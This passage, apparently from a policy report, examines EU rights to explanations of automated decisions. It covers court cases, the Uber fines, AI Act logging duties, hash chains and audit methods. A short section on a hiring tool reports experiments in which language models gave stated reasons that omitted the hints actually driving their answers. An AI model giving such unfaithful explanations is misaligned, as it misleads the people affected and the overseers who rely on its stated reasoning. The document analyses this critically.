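The top court set this judgment aside. It held that the right to an explanation covers the score behind an actual decision, not a merely possible one. The lower court had not established what the mail-order company decided about this customer or how the decision affected him.

This test follows the wording of the GDPR, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions covered by Article 22. But it can require a person to find out what a retailer's computer did on one day seven years earlier, when only the retailer would have a record of it. The man in the May 2025 case might also have struggled to meet it, because his rating meant "very good creditworthiness" and may never have led anyone to refuse him. CK would have had less trouble, since she could cite the phone contract.

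Blasek (2025) describes how a borrower in Germany can end up going back and forth between a bank and a credit agency. The bank refuses her a loan because of her score but gives her no information about it. The agency sends her a general description of its scoring and says it owes her nothing more because it didn't make the decision. She can use the SCHUFA judgment to rebut the agency's argument, but only if she can show that the bank relied heavily on the score.

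A court can make it easier to prove that a company relied on a score by presuming that it did. A court in Bayreuth did this in April 2025, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian government's legal database. It presumed that a scoring agency's client had relied on the score it paid for, and ordered the agency to explain which data had affected the score, how, and with what weight. It also held that people may claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque processing causes. In July 2025, a Munich appeal court was stricter with someone who wanted to stop an agency from scoring people automatically. The claim failed because the claimant had not shown that any company's decision rested at least largely on the score, according to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025).

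The two claimants wanted different things, so the judgments don't strictly conflict. The Bayreuth approach seems fairer for explanations, because companies rarely pay for information and then ignore it, and a company that did ignore a score can produce the evidence more easily than the borrower can. Colorado's draft rules contain a similar presumption for the same reason.

A company may also argue that an employee made the decision. Uber tried this in Amsterdam, where drivers sued after it blocked their accounts over suspected fraud. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in these decisions was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain them. The same day, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated decisions that used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles. In October 2023, a district court found Uber's response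 inadequate and held that it owed €584,000 in penalty payments, which had been building up at €4,000 a day. The Vienna court had this kind of pressure in mind for CK's credit bureau.

*The right to an explanation in practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) sorts the disputed questions in cases from across the EU into three groups: whether the right applies, what the explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests, such as trade secrets. By June 2026, the mail-order case had gone on for five years without moving beyond the question of whether the right applies.

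### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far also concerns Uber's drivers. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). On 17 August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this is the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

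The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated accounts without human involvement. The software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, such as apparent detours to inflate fares. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. These drivers immediately lost their income from Uber.

The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its use of automated decisions. This is the only part of the case about explanation, and it concerns what Uber told drivers about the system rather than a refusal to give a particular driver the reasons for his deactivation. PPC Land notes that the authority has not published how much of the €825 million fine relates to each finding, so it would be wrong to describe the whole fine as a penalty for failing to explain.

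Uber has appealed. It says people reviewed its decisions, drivers could dispute suspensions, and it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says it has discontinued the policies in question (Vimal, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals*). Uber considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out deactivations for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025, and set it at a little under half the legal maximum of 4% of turnover.

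The same French complaint had already led to two other fines, neither about explaining decisions. A €290 million fine in 2024 was for sending drivers' data to the United States. The €10 million fine of December 2023 was for a lack of transparency, but The Brussels Times' *Uber fined €10 million for lack of transparency in the Netherlands* reports that Uber had been unclear about how long it kept drivers' data and which countries it sent them to. The GDPR articles listed for this case in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, cover those general duties to inform people.

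### Fines for refusing to explain

German authorities have imposed much smaller fines specifically for unexplained refusals. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a customer's online credit card application. The customer had a good credit rating and a regular high income. When he asked why he had been rejected, the bank described its scoring in general terms but would not give the reasons for his case. In September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about €492,000 because it had automatically rejected credit card applicants with good credit ratings and failed to give them adequate reasons when they asked.

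Fines of this size may not be enough to change a lender's behaviour. Suppose that 1,000 refused applicants a year ask a lender for reasons, and that a proper answer takes an hour of work at €40, while a standard paragraph costs almost nothing. Answering everyone properly costs €40,000 a year. A lender concerned only with money would do so to avoid a €300,000 fine if

yearly chance of a fine > €40,000 ÷ €300,000, or about 13%

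The actual chance is probably much lower. Between 2018 and 2023, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases. Even an announced fine is uncertain, since close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced have been challenged or overturned. The calculation leaves out legal costs and bad publicity, and a very large fine like Uber's changes it considerably. A company with Uber's turnover has good reason to worry about even a small chance of losing €825 million, while a small lender can more easily treat the risk as negligible.

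### Penalties for breaching Article 86

Summaries of the AI Act sometimes assert that a deployer that ignores Article 86, the Act's own right to an explanation, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The text of Article 99(4), which sets those maximum amounts, does not support this. It attaches them to a closed list of duties:

- those of providers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, in Articles 16, 22, 23 and 24
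- those of deployers, in Article 26
- those of the bodies that certify AI systems, in Articles 31, 33 and 34
- the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot

Article 99(4) of the EU AI Act lists provisions whose breach can be fined, but the list omits Article 86, the right to an explanation. It includes deployers' duties only under Article 26, such as telling people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Once the postponed parts of the Act apply, an employer could therefore be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for hiding the system from job applicants, but Article 99(4) would not allow a fine for refusing to explain the system's part in a rejection.

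Article 99(1) requires each EU country to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act by companies such as deployers. A country could include breaches of Article 86, so the consequences may differ from one country to another. A job applicant can also complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. But if an employer rejects her by solely automated means, she can rely on the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for violating her right to an explanation.

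### Delay

Even successful claims have taken years:

| Who | Starting point | Latest known result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK | Final decision in her favour, October 2019 | Court of Justice ruling, February 2025 | 5 years 4 months |
| The man with the "very good" rating | Complaint, December 2018 | Order to explain, May 2025 | 6 years 5 months |
| The mail-order customer | Request, April 2021 | Top court sets judgment aside, June 2026 | 5 years 2 months |
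| The French Uber drivers | Complaint, 2020 | Fine, August 2026, under appeal | About 6 years |

In the case of the man with the good rating, the data protection authority missed its six-month deadline and later blamed its workload and the pandemic. He complained about the delay, which moved his case to the Federal Administrative Court in April 2020. It was still there four years later, when the court suspended it to wait for the ruling in CK's case.

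Courts no longer have to wait for that ruling, so newer cases may be quicker. Less than two weeks after it, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) informed the trade association for Austria's credit agencies of it in writing, which should make it harder for an agency to claim it didn't know. But the mail-order case depended on a question that the ruling had not settled in practice. The authority also warned in its July 2025 newsletter that delays in handling complaints were unavoidable, and an explanation that arrives years later is of little use to someone who needs a loan now.

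### What collective complaints, experts and fines can do

Collective complaints are the best remedy when people don't know that software made a decision about them, or have too little at stake to sue. Few people would spend years in court over €10 a month, and a driver with a blocked account may not know that software blocked it. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme could act for all the drivers at once, with one investigation instead of 171. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers seek data about the decisions, is now preparing a class action for compensation, which the fine does not provide. But collective complaints work best when people share the same problem. A collective complaint might get a lender to write better refusal letters, but it would not reveal the stranger's late payment in one applicant's file.

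Court-appointed experts can turn a vague order into specific demands, examine secret material and test whether an explanation is true. They are expensive for a dispute over something like a phone contract. However, a credit bureau applies the same calculation to many people, so an authority could have an expert check it once and use the result in every later complaint about that calculation.

Fines give companies a reason to explain decisions before anyone sues. They do little for a person who has already complained, since a company can pay the fine and still not give her an explanation. Daily penalties help her more because they keep growing until the company explains its decision, but someone must first decide what counts as an explanation.

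None of these remedies works well when the evidence is missing. A court can order a lender and its supplier to disclose the evidence each holds, and can presume against a company that can't show what its employees did. But if neither company kept the inputs, the model version or the result, an expert would have nothing to test the explanation against.

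## Laws that require AI decisions to be logged

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep some of the evidence such an expert needs. Its record-keeping duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit assessment. They apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's note *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly.

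| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 18 | Provider | Write technical documentation and keep it for the authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
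| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

### What the log has to contain

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* reproduces, also mentions checking compliance with the Act, but not helping a person challenge a decision.

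The Act lists minimum contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd by comparing them with a database. Under the text published as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, those logs must show at least:

- when each use of the system started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

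Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the Act sets no minimum contents for credit-scoring logs. A lender might argue that logging the time, the score and any error messages is enough to monitor the system, though such a log would omit the refused applicant's late payment.

### Retention and access

The lender could delete the loan applicant's log long before her dispute ends. Austria's data protection authority has six months to decide a complaint, so a company that keeps its logs for only six months could delete them before a decision is due. However, the Act requires companies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which supports keeping credit logs for longer, and other laws can set a different period. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, but Mahale notes that those rules weren't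 designed for tracing the cause of an AI system's output.

The words "under their control" create another gap, because nobody has to hold the complete record. If the lender runs its model on a supplier's computers, the lender may hold the outcome, the supplier the model's inputs, and a third company the credit report.

The technical documentation lasts much longer, but it covers the system in general and does not show what happened to one applicant. It must describe the system's version, general logic, main design choices and training data, and how its components fit together. It does not have to include a copy of the trained model. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

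According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must give an authority access to logs under the provider's control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Authorities also get full access to the documentation and training data, but can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain records through the supervising authority.

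The record-keeping articles do not give the applicant access to the log. She would have to request her personal data in it under the GDPR.

### The technical standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

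Two standards on logging AI systems are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side and had reached its final draft by June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the AI Act. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the international standard's European edition, less than six months before the duties begin.

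The European draft was open for comments until 20 August 2026. Its table of contents, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists sections on choosing events to log, storage, privacy and the special rules for biometric systems, but the public preview omits the requirements. To save time, the European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on standards that do well at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that they will leave any comments on those standards for the next version, so early users may get a standard with known faults.

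Mahale doubts that the standard has to fill the gap. The Commission's instructions require only that it cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", and Article 12 is where the gap lies. The drafters may still have gone further than the Commission asked. One AI Act standard seems to have reached the Official Journal in October 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* shows that it covers companies' quality management, not logging.

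### A useful entry for the loan

Whatever the standards require, a lender can decide for itself to record enough to reconstruct a decision. For the refused applicant, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 48,213; 10 January 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Income (I) | 0; €24,000 a year, from the application form |
| Open debts (D) | 1; three debts, from the credit bureau's report of 10 January |
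| Late payment (L) | 1; €85 in March 2025, reported to the bureau by a phone company |
| Model | Version 3.2, with a fingerprint of the model file |
| Threshold | 60 |
| Score | 35 |
| Outcome | Refuse |
| Human action | Officer 17 opened the case at 11:05:10 and confirmed the refusal at 11:05:31, without opening any other document |

The sources matter as much as the values, because the phone company's name lets the applicant recognise that the payment is not hers. On oversight, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a log can technically comply with a recording duty and still be useless as evidence if nobody can interpret its entries or tell how they are related.

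The last row would help settle whether the officer's involvement was meaningful, since 21 seconds is hardly enough to consider a case. Ordinary system logs often leave this information out. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues in its abstract that these logs concentrate on inputs, outputs and errors, although many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for checking what.

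### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

A lender in a dispute has a reason to tidy up its log. It can make later changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that matches it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, calculates each entry's hash from the hash before it:

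h(n) = H(h(n − 1), n, entry n)

Here n is the entry number, h(n) is its hash, and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function.

A toy function shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry number and the score, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and the loan applicant's is the second of three entries. Suppose the lender later changes her score from 35 to 55:

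| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| 2 | 35 | 34 | 55 | 54 |
| 3 | 80 | 21 | 80 | 61 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 54, but the log contains 34. If the lender also replaces that hash with 54, the third hash no longer matches, because the auditor gets 61 and the log contains 21. The lender therefore has to rewrite every later entry.

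The lender could rewrite the chain, since it controls the log. The new chain would be consistent and end in 61 instead of 21. To detect the change, somebody outside the lender must hold the original final hash. The lender could deposit that hash every day with an auditor or in a public register that nobody can edit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this purpose, because people must trust the operator if it alone controls the log. Article 12 requires none of these measures, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes.

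A hash chain also cannot reveal an event the system never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the software flagged all 28. For loans, the credit bureau's record of the lender's queries could serve as an outside check. If the bureau supplied 500 reports one day and the lender logged only 480 applications, someone should investigate the difference.

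### What it takes to rerun the decision

To rerun the loan decision, an expert needs the model, the threshold, the three inputs and the program that prepares them, for example by turning an income of €24,000 into I = 0. The rerun should give 35, as in the log, and a second run without the late payment should give 60.

The lender should keep a copy of every version it has used, because a version number is not enough if the lender has deleted version 3.2 or quietly changed it. An expert can then use the fingerprint in the log to check that the copy is the right one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the AI Act points towards the need for such proof but does not define it.

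### Why language models and agents are harder

Language models choose their words partly at random, and switching the randomness off doesn't make their answers fully repeatable. Mahale reports a 2025 experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers, all beginning with the same 102 tokens. The answers varied because the server processes several requests together and can round its calculations differently depending on how many there are. With software that avoids this, all 1,000 answers were the same.

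Exact reruns therefore require the same model, software and hardware. A lender that rents its model may have none of these a year later, because the developer can update or withdraw the model. If the model is still available, the lender can compare repeated runs with and without the late payment, but only if it kept the full text the model received, including the lender's instructions.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and use other programs, add further problems. A lending agent might fetch a credit report, search for the applicant's employer online, ask another model to check the result and send the decision letter. The website may have changed by the time of a dispute, so the log must contain what the agent read. An investigator also can't repeat every step, because that could send the applicant a second refusal letter. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026)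 adds that when several agents contribute, no single log contains the whole decision.

Even a complete list of steps may not reveal which one mattered. Mahale shows this with an artificial chain of four steps, each of which gives 0 or 1. The first three are coin tosses. The fourth copies the second 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The result is the average of the second and fourth steps, so the first and third have no influence. In the original run, the result was 1. An investigator then redraws one step, reruns the later ones and measures the average change in the result:

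| Step | True role | Change with new random choices | Change with the original random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Fetches the decisive information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Carries out the decision | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Rerunning the chain with new random choices makes the irrelevant first step look as important as the decisive second one, because a rerun from the first step also tosses the second coin again. Reusing the original random choices removes this error, but that is possible only if the system recorded them. Even then, a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant, because in about one run in ten the direct and indirect effects of the second step cancel out.

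Mahale derives 12 logging requirements from results like these. Recording the random choices in a reusable form adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but they can't add it later. The most demanding requirement is to save the probabilities from which the model chose each word. No provider has yet tried to meet all 12 requirements. The experiment also used a simple mathematical chain instead of a language model. A lender could record the model's written reasoning too, but that text may omit what influenced the decision.

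### Retention rules elsewhere

Other laws require companies to keep decision records for much longer than six months:

| Rules | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law (Regulation B) | The application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of the decision | 25 months after the notice, for consumer credit |
| California's employment rules | Personnel records and data that an automated decision system used or produced | Four years |
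| EU rules on high-frequency trading | Every order, including cancelled ones, and the person or algorithm responsible | Five years |

In October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, added data from automated systems to employers' existing record-keeping duty. If a worker files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act contain no such rule, although it would be a simple way to preserve evidence for disputes that continue after the logs would otherwise be deleted.

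The trading rules come closest to what the loan applicant needs. They specify what firms must record for each order, and firms that trade by algorithm must also record who changed their software, when, and who approved the change. Such a list is easier to write for trading because orders are much alike, while the AI Act covers uses as different as exam marking and border control. But lawmakers wrote a separate list for biometric identification and could do the same for credit.

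### Costs and objections

Storage is a weak objection to logging the decisions of ordinary models. If an entry takes one kilobyte, a lender with 100,000 applications a year needs only 100 megabytes. Saving every word probability from a language model takes far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two bytes per probability and 2,000 tokens of output, one decision takes 400 megabytes, and a year's decisions take 40 terabytes. At an assumed €0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost €9,600 a year. The lender could save most of that by keeping only the probabilities of the most likely words, but reruns would then be less precise.

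Privacy is a more serious concern, because the log contains people's incomes and debts, and anyone who stole a copy would get everyone's at once. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore treats a deletion policy as part of record-keeping.

A lender can delete personal details without breaking the hash chain. aiAuthZ encrypts the details and later erases them, while the hashes still prove that a decision took place and what it was. In the loan example, however, there are only eight possible combinations of inputs, so an attacker could recover the erased details by trying them all. To prevent this, the lender would have to mix a secret random number into each hash and erase that number too. Nobody can rerun the decision after the erasure,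 so the lender should wait until the time for complaints has passed. If the applicant gets her late payment corrected before then, the lender should add the correction as a new entry and keep the original, which shows what it relied on when it refused her.

Another fair objection is that nobody will read 100,000 entries a year. The Act requires deployers to monitor their systems, but banks can satisfy this by following their existing governance rules. A log can still be valuable if people open it only after a complaint, and a program can do the routine reading. It could list every refusal that would have been an approval if one recorded fact were different, and group the list by the company that reported that fact. If the phone company had attached late payments to the wrong people, its name might appear unusually often.

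The log can still omit the mistake. In the loan example, the error happened when somebody matched a stranger's payment to the applicant's file, perhaps because of a similar name or an old address. If that happened in a database at the credit bureau or the phone company, without any AI, Article 12 does not require a log of it.

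## Explanation rights and decision logs compared on the same disputes

A right to an explanation and a duty to keep logs both produce information about a decision, but for different readers and at different times. This is roughly how they compare in European law:

| | Right to an explanation | Decision log |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | Usually the affected person, by asking | The system, every time it runs |
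| Who can read the result | The person who asked | The company, and an authority that requests it |
| When the information first exists | After the decision, often weeks or months later | While the system is running |
| What it can prove | Which reasons the company gave | What the system recorded, such as its inputs and output |
| Who pays | The company, for each answer; the applicant, in time | The provider, to build it; the companies that store it; whoever reads it |
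| How to comply in form only | Send a true but empty answer | Record times and scores but no inputs |

An article in the law journal MediaLaws gives an example of an empty answer. An officer searches ETIAS, the EU's system for screening visitors who don't need a visa, and refuses a traveller permission to travel. When the traveller asks for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, the officer replies that the search led to the refusal and that someone checked the output manually. According to the article, this reply would probably satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would have no idea how to defend himself. Recital 171, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. A court could rely on that to reject the officer's answer, but recitals only guide interpretation.

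Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, worries that agreeable explanations will calm people without helping them contest anything. He objects that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. This overstates the weakness of the law, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied. But it fairly describes the applicant's position, since the company chooses what to tell her and she cannot check it.

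### A false late payment

Recourse advice would not help the refused loan applicant find the stranger's late payment in her file. She would learn of it from an explanation that listed the recorded facts, or from one that stated she would have scored 60 and received the loan without the late payment.

If the lender records inputs, the log contains the late payment from the start. But an auditor reading it would see an ordinary refusal and couldn't tell that the entry was false. Only the applicant would recognise the mistake, and she has to learn of the entry from a refusal letter or by requesting her personal data. After that, the log is very useful to her, because it proves that the lender relied on the entry and lets an expert rerun the decision without it.

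### A badly chosen threshold

Another applicant's file is correct. He has a late payment of his own, fewer than three debts and an income at or below the income threshold, so he scores 55. The lender truthfully explains that it requires 60, but this doesn't help him if 60 is the wrong number.

Suppose the lender's managers had approved a cut-off of 55 and an employee typed 60 by mistake. The log would show 60 for every decision, and anyone who compared it with the approved policy would find the error. The applicant could not detect the error from his letter, which presents 60 as the policy.

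If the managers deliberately chose 60 as the threshold, the log shows only that the lender applied it consistently. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the threshold as the lender's own ethical choice about how many wrong decisions to risk. Their grounds for reversing a decision require the lender to follow that choice, so an applicant can't use them to challenge the choice itself.

To judge the cut-off, someone needs to know who repaid. Suppose a loan earns the lender €300 if the borrower repays and costs it €1,000 if the borrower defaults. With p as the probability of default, lending is profitable when

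300 × (1 − p) > 1,000 × p, which means p below about 23%

If people who scored exactly 60 defaulted only 8% of the time, the cut-off looks too strict. The lender can't be sure, because it refused everyone who scored 55 and never saw whether they would have repaid. It could find out by lending to 200 of them, chosen at random. If 24 defaulted, it would still earn an average of €144 per loan, which would mean it had been turning away profitable customers. A single applicant can hardly demand such an experiment. Górski proposes a duty to justify the decision, which would at least make the lender give a reason for choosing 60.

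### Discrimination across many decisions

Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 foreign nationals apply for loans, and the lender approves 75% of the citizens and 60% of the foreign nationals. Its model doesn't use nationality. Every refused applicant receives an accurate letter about their debts and late payments, but none of the letters reveals the gap in approval rates. Refused applicants couldn't calculate those rates by pooling their letters, because approved applicants don't receive one.

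One of the main objections in Edwards and Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, but algorithms typically do harm through how they classify groups.

Investigators could find the gap in approval rates from a log that covers approvals as well as refusals, provided they know who belongs to which group. A gap of 15 percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance if each group has 1,000 people, but it easily could be if each has 20. The lender's log contains only income, debts and late payments, so someone would have to add nationality. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that companies must be allowed to collect such sensitive facts, because otherwise the companies cannot test whether a model has reconstructed them from other data. They want rules to stop companies from using the facts for anything else.

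The lender might reply that the foreign applicants had more late payments on record. Its formula gives identical files the same result, so an auditor would have to check whether a late payment predicts default equally well in both groups. That requires repayment records too.

Even a proven pattern would not settle an individual case, because a foreign applicant whose debts and late payment were real might have been refused under any reasonable rule. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in some American disputes over jobs and housing, statistical evidence that a process disproportionately excludes people of a particular race or gender is enough to shift the burden of explanation to the decision-maker.

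### A hiring tool's stated reason

An employer uses a language model to sort job applications. The model rejects a woman and writes that she lacks relevant experience. In fact, it marked her down for a two-year gap in her CV from when she was ill. In experiments with planted hints, language models often gave explanations that left out the hints that had changed their answers, so neither she nor the employer should assume that the stated reason is the real one.

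If the employer forwards the model's paragraph, she gets an explanation that is easy to understand but false. The log may contain an exact copy. A hash chain can prove that nobody has altered that copy since it was logged, which establishes that the model wrote the reason but not that the reason is true.

Someone could test the reason by rerunning the application several times with the gap and several times without it, if the original instructions, documents and model are still available. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), observe that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds. The employer may therefore have a duty to explain a decision but lack the evidence to do so.

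A rerun also tests only the factors someone thought to change. An examiner might change the name and postcode without thinking of the gap, which the applicant would probably suspect immediately. She can suggest that test, but in this dispute only the employer or its supplier can run it.

### Whether individual rights are the wrong remedy

Edwards and Veale compare explanation rights with online consent, where people accept privacy policies that they haven't read and can't negotiate, and companies treat this as permission. They fear a similar "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy against algorithms but gain little from it. They would put more effort into designing better systems, assessing their risks before use, and enabling regulators and campaign groups to review whole systems.

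They also suspect that explanations will fail the people who want them most. Someone who finds a decision strange may well have an unusual file, and a simplified model of a black box tends to fit unusual files worst. They acknowledge that nobody had tested this. The argument is strong against methods such as LIME, but weaker against rerunning the model itself with one fact changed. It also doesn't apply to the woman with the false late payment, because her file looks ordinary.

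In a 2018 review for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend legal scholarship, the law professor Margot Kaminski was surprised that Edwards and Veale had not discussed the right to have false data corrected, the right the loan applicant most needs. She also argued that reviewing whole systems requires some transparency. Under the GDPR, companies don't have to publish their risk assessments, and without public oversight they could gain too much influence over the rules meant to control them.

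The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, also give individual rights a firm place among the remedies. They warn, however, that such rights overburden the people who have to use them. The disputes above support Edwards and Veale on thresholds and discrimination, where an individual can find out very little, but support Kaminski on false data. A review of the whole system would probably catch a late payment recorded against the wrong person only if the same source had made many similar mistakes.

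Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, gives a further reason to keep individual rights. She identifies three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithms. Instrumental concerns are about preventing problems such as errors and bias, justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning is legitimate, and dignitary concerns are about respecting people's dignity and autonomy. She argues that the law should combine individual rights with duties that apply to whole systems, because only individual rights can fully address the last two concerns.

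On this view, the man who scored 55 deserves reasons even if they don't get him a loan. Metikoš accepts that people can value a fair procedure regardless of its result, but warns that this can also make them easier to exploit. The dignitary argument therefore supports a right to an explanation, but people's satisfaction with their explanations is poor evidence that the right works.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2021) proposes a way to connect the two kinds of rule. Companies already have to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and could use those assessments to produce explanations at several levels. *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, a summary of the proposal, lists general information about the algorithm, explanations about groups, and legal justifications of individual decisions. The group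 explanation could disclose the gap between citizens and foreigners, and the lender might have to defend its cut-off in the legal justification. But the lender would write all of this itself, so an authority would still need the logs to check it.

Individual requests can also lead to wider scrutiny. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that companies risk escaping adequate scrutiny when consumers can't find out why a decision was made.

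### Proving that a company followed its rule

Kroll and colleagues argue that a company can prove it followed a rule without disclosing the rule. They use the term "procedural regularity" for the consistent use of an announced set of rules. In their method, the company makes a cryptographic commitment by publishing a short code calculated from a document and keeping a key. Nobody can read the document from the code, and the company can't later produce a different document that matches it.

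In the loan example, the lender would publish cryptographic commitments to its decision rule, the applicant's inputs and the result. It would add a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the rule applied to the inputs gives the result, without seeing any of the three. If every decision uses the same commitment to the rule, the public can also verify that the lender didn't invent a special rule for this applicant. A court could later order the lender to open the commitments.

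This proves more than a hash chain does, but a refusal based on the false late payment would still pass, because the lender's rule does produce a refusal from the recorded inputs. A badly chosen cut-off would pass too, and Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistently applied rule can be bad policy. They suggest that a company could also prove particular facts about its rule, for example that an applicant's score would stay the same if her gender were reversed, although a model that used stand-ins for gender could still pass that test.

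The method would help the applicant more if the lender combined it with an explanation. The lender could give her the key to B, so she could see the late payment and verify that it was among the inputs sealed at the time. It could then prove, without revealing the formula, that rule A would have approved her without the late payment. This answers much of Metikoš's objection, because she would no longer have to trust the lender's counterfactual.

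Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. The methods would be much harder to apply to a large language model than to a scorecard. The lender could also destroy the keys. A court might then presume that the missing contents were unfavorable to the lender, as American courts can when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

### Keeping the evidence long enough

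A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually still supply some if the patient sues, so people can wait until a human decision looks suspicious before asking for an explanation. An AI system keeps no information about a decision unless somebody designed it to, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what it should record.

This limits their test for when an explanation is worth the burden of providing it. Among other things, the test requires some reason to suspect an error. That is sensible for explanations, but it can't determine which decisions to log, because the suspicion arises after the decision. Logs, in turn, depend on someone having a reason to read them, and an explanation can give an applicant grounds for a complaint that leads an authority to do so.

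The AI Act's minimum of six months for keeping logs is too short for this sequence. Suppose the lender refuses the loan applicant on 10 January 2028, and she requests an explanation under the GDPR on 1 March. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, the lender has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. She receives a vague answer on 1 June and complains to the authority on 15 June. If the authority has six months to decide, as in Austria, its deadline is 15 December. A lender that keeps logs for only six months could have deleted her logs in July.

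The same minimum would have failed in several real disputes. The AI Act's logging duties did not apply to them, so the deletion dates are hypothetical:

| Case | Date of the score or decision | End of a six-month log | When someone needed the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian mail-order customer | April 2019 | October 2019 | His request, April 2021 |
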